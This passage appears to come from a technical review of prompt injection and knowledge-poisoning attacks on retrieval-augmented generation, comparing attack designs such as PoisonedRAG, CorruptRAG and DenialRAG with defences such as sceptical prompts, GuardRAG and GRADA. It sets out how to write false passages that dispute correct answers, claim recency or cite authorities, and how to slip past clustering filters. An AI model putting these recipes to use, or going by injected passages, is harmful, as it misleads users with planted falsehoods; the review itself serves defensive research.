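| Llama-3-8B | Optimised string | 35% | 40% | 5% |
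| Mistral-7B | Instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Optimised string | 35% | 50% | 5% |

Shafran and colleagues used only 20 questions, so each question accounts for five percentage points, but SecAlign's advantage is large and consistent. StruQ helped against instructions on two of the three models and did not help at all against the optimised strings. Shafran and colleagues conclude that StruQ defeats instruction injection, which doesn't fit their own result for Llama-7B. They also warn that SecAlign may lead a model to ignore legitimate instructions, but they did not measure its effect on RAG answer quality.

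### Attackers who adapt

Most of these rates come from attacks that predate the defence or weren't tailored to it. A determined attacker would study the defence first. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which discusses StruQ and SecAlign, reports breaking fine-tuned defences of this kind with attacks designed around the model's architecture. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection. A low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of security. Such a result still has some practical value, because many attackers won't have the model's weights or the patience for thousands of attempts.

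Detectors have a similar weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model to look for hostile texts, and it cut the success rate of injection to 6%. It caught 95% of the texts with instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, which make false claims without giving an explicit command. EchoLeak's email also got past Microsoft's classifier because it didn't look like a command to an AI.

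### Current models

Newer models resist injected instructions much better, at least in the settings that laboratories and outside testers have chosen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across several model families and in about half of the 41 scenarios.

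A rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. VentureBeat reported rates for repeated attempts from the system card, a document of test results, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached 98% after 20, so the attacks evidently failed on some test cases however often the attacker tried.

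In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On tests of coding and computer use, however, it scored between two of Anthropic's earlier models.

All of these tests involved agents, meaning models that use tools and take actions, and none measured how often an instruction in one of five or ten retrieved passages changes an answer. The success rates of 67% to 95% for older OpenAI models are probably far too high for current ones, but agent results can't establish the current rate for RAG. In an agent, outside text usually arrives as tool output, which models are trained not to take instructions from, whereas a concatenating RAG system may put it in the user's message. The attacker also needs less from a RAG system, which only has to give a different answer, such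 as the name of another mountain, while an agent has to take an action the user did not request, such as sending out a file.

Better resistance to instructions also does not change the content of the passages. Xu and colleagues note that neither injection detection nor alignment training prevents an attacker from poisoning the collection.

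## Passages that contain false evidence

A hostile passage can mislead the model without containing a command. For example, it can state, in the tone of an encyclopaedia, that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in the world. The developer has told the model to answer from the retrieved passages, so a model that answers "Mount Fuji" is following the developer's instructions but relying on false evidence. In an injection attack, by contrast, the model follows the attacker's instructions.

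Separating instructions from data does little against false evidence. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore commands in the data, but the model still has to take facts from the data, so it can take in false claims too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested the warning and the detector from their injection tests against CorruptRAG, their own attack. With the warning, the success rate of one version stayed at 94%, and that of the other fell from 93% to 92%. The detector flagged 20% of the honest texts and 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

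Filters for odd-looking text also fail. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to detect their own hostile passages by perplexity, a measure that exposes gibberish. Perplexity filtering could not catch these passages without also flagging a large share of clean text, probably because a language model had written the false claims in fluent prose.

### From assertion to denial

PoisonedRAG is the simplest design. A language model writes about 30 words supporting the false answer, and the attacker puts the question in front of them. In Zou and colleagues' example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the passage reads like a news item about Tim Cook leaving Apple for the job. Their main requirement is that a model give the false answer when the passage is its only context. The language model met this requirement easily, in fewer than three attempts on average. But the requirement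 doesn't involve any legitimate passages, so the design doesn't prepare the text for a prompt in which another passage names Sam Altman.

CorruptRAG adds an explanation for why other passages contradict the attacker's text. The text describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as supported by recent data. An accurate passage about Everest then no longer counts against the attacker's answer, because it looks like one of the outdated sources. One version of the attack uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim can also affect related questions.

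When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added correct passages to the collection, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. Korn compared the two kinds of passage and likewise found that wording matters even when both reach the prompt.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes an attack whose passages openly dispute the correct answer. Earlier attackers tended to avoid the correct answer or address it only indirectly, since mentioning it might help the model recall it. Each DenialRAG passage has at most 100 words and four parts. It asserts the false answer, includes names and details from the question, names the correct answer with a reason why other sources supposedly reported it by mistake, and ends with an appeal to official records. In one example, the passage gives a television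 season 24 episodes instead of 23 and blames the lower figure on summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

Zhurekbay and colleagues then removed parts of the passage to see which ones mattered, using four models and three datasets. Without the denial, the average success rate dropped by 20.5 points on Natural Questions, to 58.5%, by 18.2 points on MS-MARCO, and by 12.6 on HotpotQA. A single sentence of denial worked nearly as well as the full explanation on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. A passage that corrected an unnamed error scored about 7 to 12 points lower than one that named the correct answer. These tests included retrieval, so part of each loss may come from passages that no longer reached the prompt.

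A later attack, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), combines several of these ideas. It starts from the accepted answer, invents a chain of events that supposedly made it obsolete, and attributes the new answer to several institutions. CorruptRAG only labels the correct answer as old, whereas ToxicRAG also gives a reason for the change.

### How the test shapes the success rate

PoisonedRAG's best-known results come from prompts with almost no honest text. For each question, Zou and colleagues added five hostile passages to the corpus and retrieved five passages, and hostile passages made up 96% of those retrieved on Natural Questions. The attack succeeded on 88% to 97% of the questions, depending on which of eight models answered. In most cases, the model could have gotten the correct answer only from its own memory. The attack would have succeeded close to 100% of the time against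 a model that always answered from its passages, so the results show that an attacker can fill the prompt, but not that one false passage can defeat several true ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues allowed one hostile passage among the five retrieved. Across four OpenAI models, the black-box form of PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker has no access to the retriever, succeeded on 52% to 69% of questions from Natural Questions, and CorruptRAG succeeded on 85% to 97%. The retriever returned nearly every hostile passage in both attacks, so the difference comes almost entirely from how the passages affected the models' answers.

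When one of five retrieved passages contains false evidence, the other four rarely all support the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the ordinary top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most questions, fewer than three of the five passages supported the correct answer. The others were on the right subject but did not settle the question.

Measured success rates also depend on the choice of questions. Without an attack, the system that Zou and colleagues used by default answered 70% of its Natural Questions correctly. On the rest, a hostile passage only had to replace a wrong answer or supply one where the system had none. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that their system answered correctly without an attack, and measured lower success rates for the older attack designs. With GPT-4o, a single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded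 on 33% of Natural Questions, compared with 52% in the test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. For the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, the figures were 44% and 85%. The two teams also generated their hostile passages separately, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole gap.

The table gives the success rates that Zhurekbay and colleagues measured on Natural Questions, with one hostile passage among five and no defence. CorruptRAG is the rewritten version, and the last column is for an injected instruction to give the false answer.

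| Model answering | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 77% | 89% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 66% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 83% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 44% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 60% | 60% | 34% |

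No attack works best against every model, and newer models are not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all four attacks. Injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 92% of the time, far more often than in tests of agents, which suggests that resistance in those tests doesn't carry over to a prompt that concatenates all the passages. On GPT-5.5, DenialRAG did no better than plain assertion, while CorruptRAG still succeeded on 76% of questions from Natural Questions and 91% from HotpotQA.

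These rates count any response that contains the false answer, even if the response rejects it. This problem is more serious for CorruptRAG and DenialRAG, because their passages prompt the model to discuss both answers. Zou and colleagues checked some of their PoisonedRAG responses by hand, and for the black-box attack on Natural Questions, the manual and automatic counts differed by at most five points. Zhurekbay and colleagues used only the automatic count.

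ToxicRAG's success rates of 61% to 91% come from a test in which adversarial passages were easier to retrieve. For each dataset, Lu and colleagues indexed only the genuine passages that the dataset marks as relevant to their 100 questions. This cut the Natural Questions collection from 2.7 million passages to between 115 and 127, leaving few on the same subject to compete with the adversarial passages for a place in the prompt. They state that the results don't apply to full-sized collections.

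A developer who tests accuracy on a general set of questions may not notice a successful attack. In the main PoisonedRAG set-up, Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The system retrieved hostile passages from the black-box attack for 0.3% of these questions, and none of the answers changed.

### The passage against the model's memory

Retrieval is useful only if a passage can sometimes override what the model learned in training. If a company appointed a new chief executive last week, the model should use the name in the passage rather than the one it learned in training. However, a passage that reports a false appointment looks the same as one that reports a real appointment.

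Bayes' rule shows why giving way can be reasonable. Let X be the correct answer, Y the false one, and p a passage that supports Y. Then

P(Y | p) / P(X | p) = [P(Y) / P(X)] × [P(p | Y) / P(p | X)]

The first factor on the right is the reader's prior belief, and the second is how much more likely such a passage is if Y is true than if X is. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of X and thinks passages on this subject are right 99% of the time. The passage multiplies the odds on Y by 99, and Y becomes about five times as likely as X. If the reader thinks passages are right only 75% of the time, the passage multiplies the odds by 3, and X remains about six times as likely as Y.

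An attacker would write the same passage whichever answer was true, so a passage known to be hostile has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should ignore it. Language models don't necessarily calculate this ratio, but they have the same difficulty. How much to trust a passage depends on where it came from, and the concatenated prompt contains no reliable information about its source.

*Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that an adversarial passage often led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without it. The models first answered questions without any passages, then answered the same questions with one PoisonedRAG-style passage as their only context. GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 94% to 58%, and GPT-4's fell from 92% to 33%.

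The test was multiple choice, with the correct answer, the false answer and "I don't know" as the options, so a model could lose accuracy without choosing the attacker's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 92% to 49%, but it chose "I don't know" for 35% of the questions and the false answer for only 16%. GPT-4 chose the false answer for 53%. When the passage was honest but often incomplete, Claude's accuracy was almost as low, at 55%, but it gave no wrong answers.

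Memory may also explain why the denial lost its advantage on GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a direct contradiction against what it learned in training. A claim that the answer has changed is harder to check, because even a model that has learned the old answer well has no record of what happened after its training. This fits the results for GPT-5.5, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause, and the tests that removed parts of the passage didn't include GPT-5.5.

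### The passage against other passages

When passages contradict each other, the model has to choose between them or decline to answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this choice with real web pages. They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for text on both sides. They then gave a model one paragraph for each answer and recorded which side it took. The win rate of a paragraph that supports "yes" is

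WR(p_yes, q) = the share of opposing paragraphs p_no for which the model answers "yes" to question q

Each paragraph faced at least five opponents, in both orders. For Llama-2 Chat, the data comprised 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs averaging 365 words.

Relevance to the question was the best predictor of winning. In every model tested except GPT-4, a paragraph's win rate correlated strongly with the similarity between its vector and the question's vector. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone either had no effect or made a paragraph less convincing. Opening with a statement that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence.

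An attacker who copies the question into a passage may therefore improve both the passage's ranking and its influence on the answer. Zou and colleagues suspected this when some of their black-box passages, which begin with the question, did better than passages they had optimised for the retriever. Systems that check passages for relevance have the same weakness. When Zou and colleagues tested two of them, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 77% of Natural Questions against Self-RAG and 78% against CRAG.

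Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, but the ratings had little relation to the win rates. Asking a model which passage is persuasive may therefore be a weak defence, because the response may reveal little about which passage will determine the model's answer. However, all the models in this study date from 2023, and GPT-4, the one exception on relevance, was among the strongest.

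A stated source can influence newer models when the passages are otherwise alike. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The models could not have learned the answers in training, and the two tables differed in only one fact. For each pair, Schuster and colleagues measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

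SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Here A is the answer in one of the tables, and a positive value means the sources helped A. All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven of them ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse a preference.

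This is consistent with the finding about scientific references, because Wan and colleagues added references to long paragraphs that already differed in many ways, while Schuster and colleagues compared near-identical tables in which the source was almost the only clue. Both results count against a system that reads the source from the passage itself, since an attacker can name any agency or newspaper. A label that the system adds from its own records would be more useful, as long as the attacker can't alter it.

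Claims about dates may be even more effective. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) compares how well models resolve conflicts when the prompt indicates which source is newer and when it indicates which is more reliable. Most of the models, which included versions of Gemma and Qwen3, used recency more consistently than reliability. CorruptRAG exploits this preference, and an attacker can claim that a passage is recent with no effort.

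### Asking the model to be sceptical

One remedy is to tell the model that some passages may be false. In terms of Bayes' rule, this would make the model give less weight to the passages and more to its memory. Su and colleagues compared three prompts: a neutral instruction to answer from the context, a faithful instruction to trust the context over the model's own judgement, and a sceptical instruction that let the model reject a misleading context. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions. In every column except the first, the only context is one hostile passage.

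| Model | No passage | Neutral | Faithful | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 48% | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 33% | 5% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 58% | 25% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 35% | 28% | 44% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90% | 49% | 21% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 49% | 18% | 87% |

The sceptical prompt helped the stronger models a great deal but made GPT-3.5 worse, and no model did as well as it had without the passage. The faithful prompt, which told the model to rely only on the supplied text, left only 5% of GPT-4's answers correct. This should concern developers, because that instruction is a common way to stop a model from making things up.

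Su and colleagues found similar results when they also ran retrieval, adding five hostile passages per question and retrieving ten passages. With Contriever as the retriever, the sceptical prompt raised GPT-4's F1 score from 45% to 70% and Claude's from 76% to 85%, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 41% to 39%. The F1 score combines a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted with its accuracy on all questions.

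The sceptical prompt advised caution, but it also added two answer options, each stating that the context was wrong and giving one of the two candidate answers. The model therefore saw the correct answer in the list and could reject the passage by choosing an option. In an ordinary RAG system, the model has to notice the problem and produce the right answer unaided.

Zhurekbay and colleagues have since tested sceptical instructions without a list of options, in a defence called InstructRAG. Each cell shows the attack success rate on Natural Questions before and after they added the instructions:

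| Model | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% → 61% | 77% → 74% | 89% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% → 39% | 66% → 60% | 88% → 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% → 21% | 79% → 41% | 84% → 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% → 17% | 83% → 24% | 79% → 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% → 14% | 82% → 20% | 69% → 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% → 19% | 60% → 16% | 60% → 28% |

Sceptical instructions clearly help a capable model, but they don't fully protect it. With GPT-5.2, a single hostile passage still determined the answer to about one question in five, and on HotpotQA CorruptRAG succeeded on 37% of questions. The defence tests did not include GPT-5.5, the model on which CorruptRAG had the clearest lead.

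Another defence, AstuteRAG, has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before it answers. With GPT-5.2, each attack succeeded on 9% or less of Natural Questions, but with GPT-5-mini, CorruptRAG still succeeded on 66% and DenialRAG on 68%. Both rates are much higher than with the sceptical instructions alone.

Neither study establishes how much accuracy a model loses by distrusting correct passages when its own knowledge is out of date. Su and colleagues found almost no loss with a passage written to support the correct answer, but the models could already answer 80% to 94% of those questions from memory. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured only attack success, which a model can lower by refusing to answer. On a question about last week's news, the model may remember only an old answer, and an instruction to distrust the passages could lead it to reject a true update.

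## How the number and position of hostile passages matter

Concatenating RAG has no step that counts passages, so the outcome depends on how the model weighs the text, and one hostile passage may outweigh nine honest ones. In most tests, adding ordinary retrieved passages hardly helps, but adding passages that state the correct answer helps a good deal. The evidence on the hostile passage's position is less consistent.

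### Diluting a hostile passage

Su and colleagues mixed three types of passage in the prompt. Hostile passages supported a false answer. "Untouched" passages were those the retriever ranked highest in the original collection. Corrective passages, which they call "guiding", supported the correct answer. A language model wrote the hostile and corrective passages in the same way.

They first kept the total at ten passages and raised the number of hostile ones from one to five, which lowered every model's F1 score. They then kept one hostile passage and added more untouched ones. This reduced the hostile share of the prompt but left the scores almost flat, so they hypothesised that the number of hostile passages matters more than their share.

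Another of their tests suggests a slightly different explanation. The scores may depend on the number of hostile passages relative to the number that state the correct answer, and adding untouched passages barely changes that ratio. When they combined zero to five hostile passages with zero to five corrective ones, the corrective passages raised the scores, especially when there were many hostile passages. Honest text can therefore counteract hostile text if it answers the question, but untouched passages often don't answer it. With one untouched passage as the only context, the models answered 55% to 85% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 90% to 98% for one corrective passage.

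One of their examples shows how little ordinary passages can contribute. The question is how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has, and the correct answer is 23. Four of the top ten retrieved passages were hostile, and all four gave 24. None of the six untouched passages gave the length of the fourth season. They covered topics such as audience ratings and the show's renewal for other seasons. One said that the first season had 24 episodes, which could add to the support for the attacker's false answer.

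Zhurekbay and colleagues tested dilution with DenialRAG, whose passages name the correct answer and dispute it. They always included one hostile passage and filled the other places with ordinary retrieved passages from Natural Questions:

| Passages in the prompt | Hostile share | Success with Mistral-7B | Success with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 33% | 87% | 90% |
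| 5 | 20% | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 5% | 93% | 83% |

The hostile passage was about as effective with 19 honest passages beside it as it was alone. With only 100 questions, the differences within each column could be due to chance. The system answered all of these questions correctly without an attack, so the model had access to the right answer, from either the passages or its memory, but under attack it usually gave the false one.

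Dilution also failed when there were several hostile passages. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA questions with three PoisonedRAG passages in the prompt. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when those three were a majority of five passages, and 74% of the time when they were a minority of ten. Accuracy rose only from 22% to 26%.

Adding hostile passages had a larger effect, though not in every case. An attacker gains little from a fourth or fifth passage if the first already works on most questions. When Jiao and colleagues raised the number of hostile passages from three to five out of ten, the attack's success rate against Llama-2-13B rose from 68% to 80% on Natural Questions and from 72% to 87% on MS-MARCO, but only from 74% to 77% on HotpotQA. Against GPT-4o, it rose from 22% to 40% on Natural Questions and hardly changed on the other two datasets.

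These experiments fix the number of hostile passages in the prompt, which a real system can't do. If an attacker has added several to the collection, retrieving more passages may bring more of them into the prompt. Su and colleagues added five hostile passages per question to the Natural Questions collection. With the retriever Contriever, a hostile passage ranked first for 59% of the questions, and at least one was in the top ten for 94%. A developer who raises the number of retrieved passages from one to ten to dilute an attack could therefore expose many more questions to it.

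These findings do not contradict the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, in which adding honest passages weakened PoisonedRAG. Those passages answered the question and displaced hostile ones, so they were more like Su and colleagues' corrective passages than like whatever a search returns at rank 15.

### Where the hostile passage stands

Language models often use information in the middle of a long prompt less than information at either end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". If this applied to hostile passages, a developer could weaken an attack by reordering the passages.

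Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GRADA* with one PoisonedRAG passage among five. They compared placing the hostile passage first, where the retriever normally ranked it, with placing it in the middle. They also tested the passage with and without the copied question at its start. The table gives attack success rates.

| Hostile passage | Position | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | Average |
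|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | As retrieved | 59% | 56% | 48% | 54.3% |
| With the question | Middle | 59% | 54% | 37% | 50.0% |
| Without the question | As retrieved | 66% | 61% | 51% | 59.3% |
| Without the question | Middle | 63% | 51% | 34% | 49.3% |

Zheng and colleagues report a drop of 10 points, which matches the average for the passage without the copied question. When the passage included the question, as an attacker would normally write it, the average drop was about 4 points, nearly all of it from MS-MARCO. Including the question also made the passage slightly less persuasive when the passage came first. This is evidence against the idea that repeating the question helps a passage influence the model's answer as well as get retrieved.

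Zhurekbay and colleagues moved a DenialRAG passage through all five positions and found no steady trend. On Mistral-7B, the attack's success rate from first position to last was 93%, 93%, 94%, 95% and 93%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 92%, 89%, 89%, 90% and 93%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhurekbay and colleagues used Natural Questions and put the question at the start of the passage. In the GRADA test with the same dataset and question placement, moving the passage to the middle lowered the result by only two points.

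A strong attack can also hide an effect of position. In the test without the question, the average success rate fell from 59.3% to 49.3%, a drop of one third in the odds of success. The same proportional drop in odds would lower a 93% success rate only to about 90%. With 100 questions, a drop of three points is hard to tell from chance. Success rates dip by about that much in the middle for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for Mistral-7B.

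The experiments also used different attacks and models, so they can't establish how much each of these factors contributes. The "lost in the middle" effect may plausibly explain the drop that Zheng and colleagues measured, but they did not test other possible causes. In a separate experiment on MS-MARCO, they reordered the five passages without removing any and reported a 17% decrease in attack success. The reordering also moved honest passages that resembled one another towards the front, so the hostile passage's new position may not be the only cause of the decrease.

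The order of sentences within a hostile passage can matter more than the passage's place in the prompt. DenialRAG passages normally dispute the correct answer and then reaffirm the false one. When Zhurekbay and colleagues moved the denial to the end, the attack's average success rate across four models fell from 79% to 65% on Natural Questions, from 77% to 68% on HotpotQA and from 70% to 57% on MS-MARCO. They suggest that a late denial gives the model more opportunity to recover the correct answer. The rate may also have fallen because the changed passage ends by naming the correct answer instead of the false one.

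### A gap of 47 points between two papers

Two papers differ widely on how much one hostile passage in ten harms RAG that concatenates all retrieved passages. Both used Mistral-7B and 100 questions from RealtimeQA. Xiang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 5.0%, while Choudhary and colleagues report 52.2% under an injected instruction and 50.0% under PoisonedRAG.

The systems were probably about equally accurate without an attack. Choudhary and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 72%, and Xiang and colleagues report 69% for concatenating RAG in their main RealtimeQA comparison. But under attack, the attacker's answer appeared in 66% of responses in one paper and in at most 27% in the other.

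The difference in scoring rules can't explain the gap. Choudhary and colleagues use the stricter rule, so their 52.2% could only have stayed the same or risen under the more lenient rule that Xiang and colleagues use.

Placement is a better candidate, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Choudhary and colleagues put the hostile passage at a random position, so their result averages over good and bad positions, while the threat model of Xiang and colleagues lets the attacker choose the position. But if one position gave 5% accuracy and the average over all ten was 52.2%, the other nine would have to average about 57%, and that one position would lower accuracy by more than 50 points. No test of position has found an effect close to that size. Zhurekbay and colleagues found a spread of only two points on a version of Mistral-7B, although they used a different attack and five passages.

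The prompts may also differ in where they put the question. Xiang and colleagues' formula puts it before the passages, and Choudhary and colleagues' formula puts it after them. If the actual prompts follow these formulas, a hostile passage in last place would end the prompt in the first system but be followed by the question in the second. An injected instruction might be much more effective at the end of the prompt, which could make position matter more than it did in the other tests. But neither formula gives the prompt's full wording, and a comparison of the two orders would be needed to confirm the effect.

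Random placement is clearly not a defence in itself. The results that Choudhary and colleagues report for concatenating RAG on RealtimeQA vary greatly between models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an injected instruction | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.0% | 5.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 48.4% | 21.0% |
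| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 56.0% | 24.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 52.4% | 55.6% |

Llama-2-7B fell to 5.8% under an injected instruction even with random positions, so a figure as low as 5% is plausible. It is unclear why Mistral-7B was that weak in one paper and not in the other. Differences in the wording of the hostile passages, the model version or the search results could all contribute. Settling this would require running the same hostile passages through both prompts at each of the ten positions.

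The gap affects how useful a defence appears. Choudhary and colleagues also tested keyword aggregation, a defence by Xiang and colleagues that answers from each passage separately, and measured 54.0% accuracy for Mistral-7B under the injected instruction. That would be a gain of 49 points over an undefended accuracy of 5.0%, but it is a gain of less than two points over 52.2%.

### Filters that look for groups of similar passages

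An attacker who writes several passages for one question usually makes the same false claim in all of them. Jiao and colleagues examined 900 cases from three attacks and three datasets, and in 896 of them the hostile passages were closer to one another than to the benign ones. Several defences try to find and remove the group of similar passages before the model answers.

GuardRAG, the filter by Jiao and colleagues, works in three steps. It first retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates, keeping the higher-ranked copy.

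It then converts each passage into a vector and measures the distance δ from each passage to its nearest neighbour. It sorts these distances, finds the largest gap between two consecutive values and sets a threshold in the middle of that gap:

τ = (δ below the gap + δ above the gap) ÷ 2

A clustering algorithm starts with every passage in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining groups are further apart than τ. If τ comes out above about 0.70, GuardRAG sets it to zero so that loosely related passages don't merge.

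Finally, it scores each group of at least three passages by

S = relevance × log(size + 1) × 1 ÷ (spread + ε)

Relevance is the similarity between the question and the centre of the group, spread is the average distance of the passages from that centre, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and gives the remaining passages to the model.

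In one example, the question was what title a football statistics body gave in 1992 to the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel. Five hostile passages contained the wrong answer, "World's Best Defender". Their nearest-neighbour distances were between 0.32 and 0.36, while those of the other five passages were at least 0.61. The threshold was therefore 0.49, and only the hostile passages formed a group. After GuardRAG removed them, the model gave the correct answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper".

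With three hostile passages among ten on HotpotQA, GuardRAG cut the attack's success against Llama-2-13B from 74% to 3% and raised accuracy from 26% to 86%. Retrieving extra passages did little by itself but helped when combined with the filter. When the filter had only five passages to work with, accuracy reached 60%, because removing three hostile ones left little evidence. The filter makes no extra calls to a language model and took 7.7 seconds per question, compared with 12.0 for the defence by Xiang and colleagues on the same hardware.

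An attacker can try to keep the hostile passages from being grouped together. Jiao and colleagues split five hostile passages into groups of three and two, with different wording in each, but GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. GuardRAG removes only one group, so it must usually have put all five passages in the same one. A stronger attacker, who could see the filter's output and choose five passages from 15 candidates, succeeded on 23% of questions and reduced accuracy to 64%.

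A much simpler way to evade GuardRAG is to add only one hostile passage. The filter removes only groups of at least three, so even two would escape it. It may then remove honest passages instead, if they form the only group that large. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes unreliable when few hostile passages reach the prompt.

TrustRAG also looks for clusters of similar passages, but then has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge and with one another. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it against single hostile passages on Natural Questions. Averaged over their six models, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 54.5% to 49.0%, CorruptRAG's from 74.5% to 60.5% and DenialRAG's from 78.2% to 42.3%. With only one hostile passage, there was no hostile cluster to find, so the comparison with the model's knowledge probably accounts for most of the reduction. That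 would also fit the larger effect on DenialRAG, whose claims are easier to check against the model's knowledge than CorruptRAG's.

### When honest passages agree

Honest sources also repeat one another. Ten web pages about the highest mountain would probably all name Everest in similar sentences, and a filter that removes groups of very similar, relevant passages could wrongly flag them as a coordinated attack. This risk grows as more sources support an answer.

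Jiao and colleagues measured the problem by adding copies and paraphrases of correct passages to prompts that contained no hostile ones. Accuracy stayed at 90% with near-identical copies, because GuardRAG removes duplicates first. Paraphrases were not removed as duplicates and formed groups. GuardRAG then removed an average of 3.6 passages per question, and accuracy fell to 72%. News reports of the same event are more like paraphrases than copies, so a news search could well lose accuracy this way every day without any attack.

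Hostile and honest passages can also end up in the same group, because the vectors capture what a passage is about much better than which answer it supports. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, the system retrieved five hostile passages naming Montgomery County and four honest ones supporting Lehigh County. All nine had the same subject and similar wording, and GuardRAG removed them together, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, but it could not have done so for a fact it had never learned.

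GRADA, the filter by Zheng and colleagues, makes the opposite assumption and trusts passages that resemble one another. It connects each pair of retrieved passages, i and j, with a weight:

w = max(sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

Here sim is a similarity score, q is the question and α is usually 0.4. The subtraction penalises passages that closely resemble the question. GRADA then passes scores along these connections repeatedly, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by their links. It keeps the five highest-scoring passages of the ten retrieved. A single hostile passage usually resembles the question more than it resembles the legitimate passages, so it tends to rank near the bottom.

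GRADA works even where GuardRAG has nothing to detect. With one PoisonedRAG passage and GPT-3.5-Turbo, it cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 10% on HotpotQA. It took about 0.05 seconds per question. GRADA reduces accuracy most on multi-hop questions. Without an attack, it lowered the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 64% to 50% on HotpotQA, but raised it slightly on Natural Questions. A multi-hop question may need one passage about a film and another about its director's birthplace, and GRADA can discard one of them because the two have little in common.

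GRADA also weakens as the number of hostile passages grows, because they improve one another's scores. When half of the retrieved passages were hostile, it removed only 38% of them. The hostile passages in these tests were not designed to resemble the genuine ones. A passage that copied a few sentences from a genuine article and changed one name might score much better.

A tight group of passages may be an attack or a well-established fact, and similarity alone can't distinguish them. GuardRAG would delete the group and GRADA would promote it, so each suits a different number of hostile passages, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Zheng and colleagues mention merging similar passages as a compromise, so that a group counts only once. An attacker would then gain nothing from repetition, and one passage from an accurate group would remain. However, they used this idea only to justify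 testing a single hostile passage and did not evaluate it as a defence. Merging would also hide agreement between independent sources, which may be the best evidence against one false passage.

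## How passages influence one another through attention

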